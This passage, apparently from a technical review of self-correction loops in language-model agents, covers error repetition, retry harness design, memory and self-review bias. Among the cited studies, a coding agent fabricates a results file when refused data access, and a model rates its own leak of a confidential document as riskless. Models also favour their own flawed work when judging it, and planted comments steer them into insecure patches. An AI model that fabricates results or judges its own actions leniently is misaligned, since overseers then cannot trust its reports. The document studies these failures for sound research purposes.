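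The failure mark's contribution was positive, whereas a useful error message would have made it negative. The message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and its argument again when explaining the error. In a second test, on Python programs with real error output, the messages made repetition less likely, but only very slightly. For SmolLM2-360M, the presence of the program raised the log-probability of repeating it by 71.02, and the error output lowered it by 0.67.

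The message "Call recorded." might suggest success, so Gumaan repeated the calculation with a message that explicitly reported success. The error message's text still accounted for most of the effect. A neutral message of the same length as the error message gave a similar result, so length was not the main cause. Recording the failure of a different call raised the probability of the broken call far less.

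Rewording the error message as a one-word category or a detailed hint about the correct argument did not measurably change the chance of repetition, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Quoting the failed call in the error message made repetition more likely, and a second failure of the same call increased the chance much more. Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own calls on 24 tasks. When the model was told not to repeat failed calls, 24% of its failed calls were exact repeats, compared with 31% without the instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It solved 14 tasks with the instruction and 10 without it, for reasons Gumaan leaves open.

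The main measurement doesn't fully represent a real loop, because Gumaan supplied the mistakes instead of letting the models make their own. A call that a model has just chosen is already probable, so its probability has less room to rise. When Qwen2.5-0.5B made its own mistakes, at temperature 0, it repeated them less often if the harness kept the failure on record than if it deleted it.

### Whether larger models repeat themselves

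Results from models this small cannot show whether the effect holds for large ones. In each model family Gumaan tested, the effect was weaker in the larger model. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan argues against relying on the estimate.

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, again on failed tool calls. Some failures were temporary, such as a dropped connection, so the model should have repeated the call exactly. When the error was left in the tool's reply, five of the first six models did so in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. These models gave up too soon, which is the opposite of the mistake Gumaan's models made. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the call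 in 98% of those cases, but it also kept making calls in 98% of the cases where the system had denied permission and it should have stopped. Whether a model tends to give up or keep trying seems to depend on its family as well as its size.

### Why the text has such a pull

Gumaan points to induction heads, components that match the current token with earlier occurrences of it and raise the probability of whatever came next. When a model writes `find_contact(name=` a second time, an induction head makes the name that followed it the first time more likely, even if an error message came after that call. Other heads suppress copying, so the outcome depends on which are stronger.

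This mechanism explains exact repeats well, but it explains less well why an answer in the Game of 24 keeps a draft's structure while changing the numbers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn from coherent text, in which later passages build on earlier ones. Following the context is therefore usually useful, and it helps when the draft is right. Some of their evidence supports this explanation. After they trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it rejected a draft, the model did better with wrong drafts but worse with correct ones, as one would expect if following the context had hurt it with the former and helped it with the latter.

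*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) offers suggestive evidence from a different setting, an agent working on a mechanical puzzle. The agent often repeated the same sequence of actions, and conditions with more of these loops had lower success rates. Loops were less common when observations were noisier. This may be because noise makes each stretch of the record look different and so gives the model less to copy, though the link is only a correlation.

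The explanations of human fixation partly match these mechanisms. If fixation is blocked retrieval, the right answer should become harder to reach. Gumaan's correct call instead became more probable, because it shares most of its tokens with the broken one. But the broken call's probability rose far more, so the correct call became less likely relative to it. The suggestion about coherent text is closer to a designer's assumption that an example must be there because it is good. Linsey and colleagues' engineers may have reasoned this way, since they tended to think that the flawed press had influenced them for the better. Neither explanation of human fixation involves word-for-word copying, which was most of what Gumaan measured.

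### Instructions that name the thing forbidden

An instruction not to do something usually has to name it, which adds another mention of it to the context. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models became more likely to produce a word after an instruction not to mention it. A few attention heads in the middle layers amplified the word while earlier layers suppressed it. The title refers to an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, in which people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of it.

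Bans seem to fail more often because they are too weak than because they backfire. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, and forbade that word. A typical task was to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris". At temperature 0, the model used the forbidden word in 624 of the 2,500 cases.

The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of those failures, compared with 13% of the successes. In another 40% of failures it had lowered the probability clearly but not enough, and in the rest it had made little difference. The model gave the forbidden word more weight than the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so unequal attention to the ban does not explain the failures. The two groups diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers.

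The best predictor of failure was the word's probability before the ban. In sampled answers, the model broke the ban 5% of the time when that probability was below 0.2, and 44% of the time when it was 0.8 or more. This suggests a problem for retries, because a failed draft usually resembles what the model was most likely to write anyway. A ban on the draft's approach would then fail most often when the model is most likely to repeat it.

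Stronger wording may not help either. In one conversation layout that Woo and colleagues tried, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool again in all 60 trials despite the instruction "Do not call any tool again". When they put a note about the error in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

### When feedback helps

Feedback works much better when it contains something the model did not know or could not work out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared models revising a flawed answer with and without an outside comment. On naturally occurring cases, the comment raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. On artificially damaged answers, it raised the small model's share from 42.7% to 77.9%. The flawed answer was present in both conditions, so these figures measure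 the effect of the comment. They don't show whether a fresh attempt without the flawed answer would have done better still.

For tool calls, Woo and colleagues added one sentence to the error message. When an argument was wrong, they used it to tell the model that the error showed what to change and that it should call again with the corrected value. Qwen3-8B made the right next move in 2% of these cases without the sentence and in 100% with it. Because the sentence amounts to an instruction, the result shows only that the model could follow a diagnosis, not that it could make one. It doesn't contradict Gumaan, whose hints failed to make much smaller models less likely to write the old call, because suppressing a wrong call is a different task from finding the right one.

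Such advice also works better when it is accurate. Woo and colleagues built a system that guessed the kind of failure from the wording of the error and advised the model to retry, correct the call or stop. On ToolMaze, a test of recovery from tool failures, the system raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It did so even though its advice was correct for only about 30% of the errors. Success was another 17 to 19 points higher when the advice was based on the true kind of failure. In a separate trial, a coding agent had to use a data service that refused it access. The agent made up a results file in 5 of 12 runs without the advice, but reported the problem in every run with it.

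Locating the error helps some models. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models checked their own reasoning, located the mistake and then corrected it. When the correction step included the model's account of the mistake, GPT-OSS-20B's improvement rose from 10.4% to 19.6% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 11.1% to 22.0%. A bare label had helped these two models least in the mathematics contests. For the smaller Llama and Qwen models, the account made little difference or did harm, possibly because they had located the wrong mistake.

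More detailed feedback does not guarantee a better result. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested feedback ranging from "The answer is wrong!" to a stronger model's explanation of the faulty step, and models still struggled to make full use of it. Woo and colleagues cite one study in which naming the permitted alternatives raised repairs from 14 to 36 of 50 tasks, and another in which raw database errors worked about as well as more elaborate feedback. Good feedback is also hard to recognise by its wording. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), hints that led small models to a correct answer used much the same vocabulary as hints that didn't.

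An error signal is also harmful when the answer was right. Zhang and colleagues tracked how strongly each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. "Are you sure?", though meant as a neutral question, had nearly the same effect inside the model as "You are wrong." When the researchers questioned GPT-3.5 for ten rounds, it changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times. It is safer to send an error signal only after a test, a person or some other outside check has found an error.

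Good feedback on the faulty summing function would report the failed test and point to `range(n)` as the cause. It would also require the function to take about the same time for any n, which rules out the slow method without mentioning a loop. Rana recommends this kind of positive wording over a ban, but has not yet tested whether it works better.

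## Choosing what to carry over from a failed attempt

The developer of a harness must decide how much of a failed attempt to keep in the model's context for the next one. The table lists the main options, from keeping everything to keeping nothing.

| What the model sees | Cost | What it loses | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | A longer context on every later call | Nothing | The same call or method comes back |
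| The last few turns | Very little | Early requirements and findings | The agent breaks a rule from the start of the task |
| A corrected draft | One extra model call | The original working | A tidier draft with the same wrong idea |
| A filtered draft | Two extra model calls | Sound steps that the model rejects | A wrong step survives the filter and now looks reliable |
| A description of the failure | Almost nothing | The code or working itself | The model writes something new without finding the fault |
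| Nothing | Repeating any useful work | Everything learned, including test results | The model makes the same mistake as if for the first time |

### Keeping the transcript, or only the end of it

Almost every agent framework keeps the full transcript, according to Gumaan. The main argument for doing so is that the model can see what went wrong and stop repeating it. Practitioners cited by Woo and colleagues want failed actions kept in the context for this reason. They also want the harness to add text but never edit it, so that a server can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged part of the context.

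That saving matters little if the harness edits only the latest failure. On real coding histories, the server reprocessed a median of 965 tokens when Woo and colleagues replaced the failed call with a note, and 1,081 when they kept the call and added the note after it.

Deleting the call caused a different problem. Llama models often failed to stop after an error they could not fix, such as a refused permission, even though a note described the failure. Keeping the call and putting the same note in a new user message avoided this. No layout was best for every model, so harness builders have to test layouts on the model they use.

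A sliding window keeps only the last few turns. Sinha and colleagues tried one on their running-sum task with Google's Gemma3 12B, and the model stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. The task suits this method unusually well, because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. Even in this task, a window can't remove an error in the last total. In a coding task, a window might drop a requirement that the user stated at the start, and nothing left in the context would reveal the omission.

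### Correcting or filtering the draft

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning a wrong draft before the model used it. In the first, the model revises the draft into a full solution, which replaces the original in the context for the final attempt. In the second, filtering, the model first writes a plan from the problem alone, with no working and no answer. It then picks out the steps in the draft that are correct and fit the plan, and the harness puts only those steps into the context for the final attempt.

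The table shows some of the results. The scores, including those for an uncleaned draft, come from final attempts in which the prompt did not tell the model to check the draft.

| Model and task | No draft | Uncleaned draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 66.3% | 57.5% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
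| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 55.6% | 31.9% | 50.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| Nemotron-7B, MMLU-Redux | 56.5% | 16.0% | 19.6% | 51.6% |

Across six models and eight tasks, filtering beat the uncleaned draft in all 48 comparisons and revising beat it in 47. Overall, neither method fully restored clean-slate accuracy, as Cheng and colleagues conclude, but a filtered draft matched or beat a clean slate in 19 of the 48 comparisons, and a revised draft did so in 13.

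These results don't show that a cleaned draft is better than no draft. The model made two or three calls per answer instead of one, and Cheng and colleagues estimate that cleaning at least doubles the compute. The plan used to filter the draft was also clean-slate work. The drafts came from other models, often stronger ones, so Qwen3-8B may have picked up steps that it could not have found alone. A fairer test would compare cleaning with a vote over clean-slate attempts, using the same number of calls for each.

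Revising did worst on multiple-choice questions. No model given a revised draft reached its clean-slate score on GPQA or MMLU-Redux. With a revised draft, Qwen3-32B scored 30.2% on MMLU-Redux, below the 40.5% it scored when told to check the raw draft. The wrong draft is in the model's context while it revises, so contextual drag can affect the revision, and the final attempt then starts from a more polished version of the mistake.

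### Training a model to start afresh

A developer can also leave the context unchanged and train the model to disregard a bad draft. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B this way on 80,000 examples. In half of them, the draft was wrong, and the researchers followed a check that correctly rejected it with a solution the model had written without seeing the draft. The other half contained a correct draft, which the model checked and then reused.

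With a wrong draft in the context, training raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 17.5% to 40.6%, still short of the 51.9% it had scored before training with no draft in the context. Scores on the other three contests rose by only 2 to 7 points. Cheng and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer, which raised the scores by 2 to 5 points.

Training made the model worse at using correct drafts. Its score on AIME 2024 when given one fell from 73.1% to 50.6%, and it lost 25 to 28 points on the other contests. The new AIME score is close to the model's clean-slate score before training, which suggests that it had learned to ignore drafts in general, even though half of the training examples showed it how to reuse them.

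Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the share of drafts that are right, r. On AIME 2024, the untrained model scores 73.1r + 17.5(1 − r) and the trained one scores 50.6r + 40.6(1 − r). The scores are equal at r = 0.51, so training helps only if about half of the drafts or more are wrong. On AIME 2025, where training helped much less, the same calculation gives r = 0.07, so more than nine drafts in ten would have to be wrong. If a test has already identified the wrong drafts, the harness can delete them without any training.

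### Describing the failure without showing it

A description of a failed attempt can keep the diagnosis while leaving out the text that a model might copy. In Gumaan's simulated office, the harness raised the errors itself, so it could replace a failed call with a short line giving the tool's name and the kind of mistake, such as a badly formatted argument. This removed 76% of the increase in the probability of repeating the call. A bare note that the attempt had failed reduced that probability at least as much, so the benefit came from leaving out the call. The model still needs the diagnosis to correct the call.

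Gumaan also compared harnesses on the 24 tasks in which Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own calls. Some harnesses blocked the model from repeating the exact text of earlier failed calls during generation.

| What the harness did with a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept it | 31% | 29% | 10 |
| Kept it and blocked a repeat | 8% | 12% | 10 |
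| Replaced it with a description | 16% | 8% | 8 |
| Replaced it and blocked a repeat | 7% | 4% | 8 |
| Deleted it | 80% | 67% | 8 |

Less repetition did not lead to more success. In one run, the model kept writing the same faulty call to save a file. When the harness blocked that text, the model added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument. Many of its other failures did not involve repetition, since 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a call. Gumaan also expects a description to work badly when the fault is in a single value, because the model may have to see that value to notice the fault.

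A harness can use past failures without putting any of them in the agent's context. *SWE-Trail* (2026), which presents a method for collecting training data from coding agents, describes a task on which five attempts had failed. Each time, the agent had made the same one-line edit without testing it. On the next run, the harness watched for an edit followed by several reads or searches and no test. When this pattern appeared, it had the agent propose eight next actions. One was a test command, which produced the deciding evidence, and the agent solved the task. The agent had never seen the failed attempts, so it could not copy them. However, this is a single example chosen to illustrate the method.

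### When a clean restart helps

Deleting the failed call led to by far the most repetition, yet Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry and calls this "always beneficial". Yang's conclusion follows from the assumption that every clean attempt is independent of the first and equally likely to succeed. At temperature 0, however, the same context always produces the same output, so a clean retry fails exactly as the first attempt did.

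With random sampling, a clean retry can produce a different answer. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 70% chance of making one particular wrong call, a 20% chance of making the right call and a 10% chance of making another wrong call. The chance that at least one of five clean retries contains the right call is then 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. At temperature 0.5, the chance of the right call drops to about 7% per retry, and the chance over five retries is only 32%. A clean restart therefore works better with more randomness, at least for a mistake like this one, though too much would cause errors elsewhere.

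The small puzzle networks that Illouz tested behave the same way. Restarting with nothing changed repeated the failed run exactly and recovered no puzzles. When each restart began from a new random answer, up to 64 restarts recovered 96% of the failed Sudoku puzzles and 54% of the mixed ones.

Gumaan's 80% is therefore close to the worst case for a clean restart. It comes from one very small model, and many working agents are less predictable. Woo and colleagues cite studies in which agents reached different outcomes when rerun on the same input. Gumaan's broader rule still seems sound: the context should change after a failure, and the change should be something other than the failed action. Hudes's fresh conversations met that condition because they contained a short note about the failure, and the model also switched to reasoning.

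A clean restart is only partly like a person taking a break. The person forgets some of the failed attempt, but also comes back changed after sleeping, talking to somebody or thinking about another problem. A clean restart removes the whole attempt from the model's context and leaves the model unchanged, so any difference in the next attempt has to come from sampling or a new note.

Filtering is closer to giving people a new framing, because the model writes its plan before it sees the draft. Linsey and colleagues gave their academics a new framing, but it only partly undid the influence of the flawed press. Filtered drafts, however, sometimes led to better results than starting from scratch. One reason for the difference may be that the harness removed the rejected parts of the draft from the context.

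### Combining several attempts

The case for keeping past attempts is stronger when the model has several to compare. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) describes Parallel-Distill-Refine, a method in which the model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a summary of limited length, and uses the summary to write the next set. The model makes a new summary from the latest drafts in every round, so the context does not keep growing. An old mistake drops out unless the new drafts or the summary repeat it.

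*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) carries over whole solutions instead of a summary. The model starts with a set of independent solutions and combines a few at a time into an improved one. The improved solutions form the set for the next round. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters matched the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini using this method. On five benchmarks, which included contest mathematics and programming, it also did better with this method than with purely independent attempts or purely sequential refinement.

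These methods can be consistent with the evidence for contextual drag. They do put wrong drafts into the context, but the model sees several attempts, some of which may be right, and those in the first set cannot have copied from one another. If half of the solutions are right and the model combines three chosen at random, at least one of the three is right 87.5% of the time. If only a fifth are right, that figure falls to 49%, and at least two of the three are right only 10% of the time.

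Cheng and colleagues found that models can struggle when wrong drafts outnumber correct ones, so combining drafts should work best on problems the model already solves fairly often. Models can also be trained to combine solutions, and *Recursive Self-Aggregation* reports significant gains from doing this with reinforcement learning.

A method that combines attempts can also discard a rare correct answer while raising average accuracy. To detect this, one can count the problems with at least one correct solution and compare that with the count from an equal number of independent attempts. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses this measure, with 60 independent answers per problem as the baseline.

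### Memory kept across tasks

Some agents store records of past tasks and retrieve them for similar tasks, so an error in one task can affect later ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes "experience-following", in which an agent given a stored record tends to copy the actions in it. This helps when the record is good, but when it contains an error, the agent tends to repeat it. If the harness then stores the result, the memory contains the error twice.

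The study measured the damage with AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's path. The researchers compared a memory of the agent's own paths with a memory of the correct paths. Every strategy for adding records did worse with the agent's own paths. When the memory contained only correct paths, making it much larger made little difference, so the researchers tested ways of deleting records.

Rules inferred from past attempts can spread errors further. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). Suppose an agent concludes from a few household tasks that it should always search the kitchen first. It then starts every search there, and the records of those searches make the kitchen seem like the natural place to start. Even if somebody deletes the rule, the agent may infer it again from the records.

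Wang and colleagues tested different kinds of memory with three models on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds and then attempted tasks it had not seen. The table gives the average over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
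| Rules inferred from them | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records, plus temporary advice for each task | 59.9% |

On average, agents did better with any kind of memory in the table than with none, but adding rules to the records made them do worse. Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 20.0% of the science tasks with records alone, 9.4% with no memory, and 7.2% with both records and rules.

In the most successful design, the agent kept the records, wrote advice from them when a new task seemed to need it, and deleted the advice afterwards. It also used past results to choose what kind of advice to write, so deleting the advice may explain only part of its advantage. Wang and colleagues' evidence that errors passed from old rules into new ones is indirect, because they found only associations between earlier and later rules.

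### One coding agent after a failed test

Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that returns a customer's next billing date, one month after the last. It installs a package, starts a test database and writes a function that adds the number of days in the current month to the last billing date. Of 42 tests, 41 pass. The failing test starts from 31 January 2026 and expects 28 February, but the function returns 3 March.

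Choosing which machine state to keep is separate from choosing which context to keep. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a retry from the original repository loses installed packages, databases and running services. Here those are still useful and the fault is in one file, so the harness should restore only that file. If the failed run also wrote wrong dates to the database, the harness should restore the database from a copy made before the run.

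This function uses the wrong method, so leaving the failed code in the context is risky, even though the code is short and almost right. An agent that can see it may well just add a special case for February. The failing test would then pass, but a customer last billed on 31 March would still be billed on 1 May instead of 30 April. Keeping the code would be reasonable if the error were an undefined name.

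*FC-SWE* (2026), which trains coding agents on their own failures, offers a useful order for the new prompt. Its harness first tells the agent that the last attempt failed and that the repository is clean, then gives the error output, and adds a shortened copy of the old code at the end. The agent may keep, revise or discard that code. For the billing function, it is safer to leave the code out:

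```
The previous attempt failed. The source file is back in its original state.
Failed test: one month after 31 January 2026
Expected 28 February 2026, returned 3 March 2026
The other 41 tests passed.
Requirement: the result must always fall in the next calendar month.
```

The harness can fill in everything from the test output except the last line, the requirement, which has to come from a person or another model. Omitting it is better than guessing. The note already makes the context different from the first attempt's, but a temperature above 0 is still sensible in case the agent arrives at the same method again.

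The harness builder may also want to stop unpromising attempts before they reach the tests. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites a system that saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens this way, with a target of 5% false alarms. But an attempt's length is not a good enough reason to stop it. The same paper cites a study in which the apparent link between long attempts and failure changed substantially once the researchers compared attempts at the same task.

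If the second attempt fails the same test, the agent has probably learned most of what it can from that test. Once somebody has added tests for the ends of other months, the harness can start several independent attempts from the same note and keep one that passes. For later tasks, the harness should store the attempts with their test results rather than a general rule. A rule such as "never add days to a date" would mislead the agent the next time a customer has 30 days to pay.

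## Choosing who reviews the work

Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so a self-correction loop needs a reviewer to find the rest. The simplest option is to have the model that did the work review it in the same conversation. The harness can also open a fresh session with the same model and show it only the finished work, or send the work to a different model. A reviewer in the same conversation has the author's context and parameters, one in a fresh session has only the parameters, and a different model has neither, although it may have learned from much of the same text.

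### People judging their own arguments

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tricked people into reviewing their own work as if it were a stranger's. The 237 participants chose answers to five short logic problems online and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their answer and an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the reminder was false and the answer and argument attributed to the other participant were their own.

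Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed the switch. Of those who had not, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so they were selective as well as critical. A second experiment, with 174 people, gave similar figures. Participants in that experiment also gave a quick answer first, then justified it and could change it. While writing their justifications, they changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that was not significant. The same people judged the arguments much better when they thought someone else had written them.

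However, the trick made participants believe both that somebody else had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues think the disagreement matters a great deal, because people check an argument more carefully when they reject its conclusion. A model in a fresh session has no earlier answer to defend, so it may be less strict than these participants. On the other hand, about half of the participants saw through the trick, and a model in a fresh session can't recognize its own argument by remembering the earlier session.

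### Rating an action where it happened

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In the baseline, the model rated an action presented in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other two formats, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in its next turn.

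One of the tasks was to write patches for real software issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked. The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

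Suppose a reviewer rates three passing patches 9, 8 and 6, and two failing ones 7 and 3. There are six pairs of one passing and one failing patch, and the passing patch has the higher rating in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding a point to every rating would not change the AUROC. But if the reviewer is lenient only toward the worst patch and gives it 8 instead of 3, three pairs are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUROC drops to 3.5/6, or 0.58.

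The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. This means that it ranked about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs of one passing and one failing patch in the wrong order. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, and this leniency is harmful because it makes the two harder to tell apart.

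The AUROC was 0.99 in both formats that had caused trouble when the reviewer rated a fixed set of patches it had not written. A developer who tested a reviewer on stock examples would therefore overestimate how well it judges its own work. The size of this gap is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text gives these figures for Claude Sonnet 4, but the caption of the matching chart describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the comparison is partly between two models. However, Khullar and colleagues also had models rate each other's patches, and the bias was concentrated in cases where a model rated its own.

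In another task, the researchers planted comments in the code that led the models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

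When the researchers varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could think before rating insecure code, the bias did not change consistently. They tested only short exchanges, so the size of the effect in a long agent session is unknown.

### Saying outright who wrote it

In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, telling a model that it had produced an action had little effect on its ratings. When the action appeared in a new conversation and only the stated author changed, a model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This suggests that models don't go easy on something merely because they believe it is theirs.

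Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated these selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the models wrote no new text, a judge could not recognise its own prose.

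The researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by another model that the judge had rated about equally, then attached true and false labels. The judges' own selections averaged 4.92 with the label "your own selection" and 4.50 with the label "another language model". Other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48 with the same labels. All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labeled as their own, and the true author made almost no difference.

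The two results differ less than their descriptions suggest. A shift of 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Chae and colleagues found their shift significant when compared with zero, while Khullar and colleagues found theirs small when compared with the much larger effect of the action's place in the conversation. Labels may also matter more for stories, which people judge by taste, than for code. A harness can avoid the problem by not naming the author in the review prompt.

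### Able to correct an error, but not doing it

A model that overlooks a mistake may be unable to recognise it, or it may be able to recognise it but not try. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, for example, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the wrong answer is already in the model's reply when it starts to write. The test used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 solutions containing mistakes that models had made.

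Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer in 99.7% of cases when the error was the user's and in 42.7% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop between those two rates, was 57% (1 − 0.427/0.997). Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot over all three sets was 64.5%.

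Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word doesn't indicate what is wrong, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%. In thinking mode, it recovered from 89.4%.

Tsui also found that the internal activity of two small models differed between the two versions in a consistent direction. When Tsui shifted the activity towards the user-message state while a model processed its own error, the model made more corrections. A random shift of the same size generally did not have this effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

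The two versions differ in more than authorship. A model has to respond to a user's message, but a reply that already contains an answer may look finished, and then the most likely continuation is to stop. "Wait" may therefore work partly by keeping the model writing. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the position in the conversation. Every example in the benchmark also contains an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, as "Are you sure?" did in earlier experiments.

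The 64.5% also can't be used to estimate how many errors a loop would catch by moving its drafts into a user's message. When Tsui tried this with mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond the models' ability, or the models may have needed a stronger prompt to look for them.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own replies. Their training data is probably the reason. The typical example in ordinary training sets contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example in two sets generated by reasoning models contains 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

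Claude Sonnet 4, the newest proprietary model in the benchmark, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. No published test appears to cover the models released in late 2026. Most of them reason before answering, so they probably correct more of their errors as they write. That would not make them fair reviewers, because the reasoning models that Khullar and colleagues tested still judged their own finished work leniently.

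### What a fresh session leaves in place

A model that reviews its own work in a fresh session can't see the earlier conversation, but it still has the parameters that produced the mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a new session, without being told which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than the other models', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was as a reviewer and how convincing its errors were.

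The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts half of the wrong answers from other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own wrong answers, and 8.53 means about 90%. When a model answered the question again without seeing its wrong answer, it made the same or a compatible mistake in 79.0% of cases, so favouritism need not be the cause. Such errors are correlated, meaning that several attempts or reviewers share them more often than they would if they erred independently. The figures are probably worse than usual, because these models accept far more wrong answers about medical images than about everyday images.

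The same models reviewed better when given a narrower task. Jin and colleagues had the model produce a rival answer and name the visible difference between it and the original. In a new session, the model then checked the image for that difference without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the model's wrong approvals and 12.1% of its correct ones.

### Self-preference

Models used as judges often rate their own output higher than others', which researchers call self-preference. It is easy to overestimate because a strong model's answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own bad answer with how often it favours an equally bad one from a similar model. Chae and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the self-preference in earlier measurements came from judges struggling with hard questions. In their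 blind test, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges who gave almost everything the same scores, they found a difference of 0.003 points.

Other recent studies still find some self-preference, particularly where the judge reads whole answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it on programming tasks even among the outputs whose wording was most predictable to the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers made very little difference. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount, so a reviewer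 from the same family as the model that wrote the answer may be no more neutral than that model.

### When a different model helps

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters as both solvers and reviewers. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a reviewer accepts 54 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Then 54 of the 70 accepted answers are right, or 77%, and the gain is 17 points. If the reviewer instead accepts 36 of the wrong answers, the gain is zero, because 54 of 90 is 60%.

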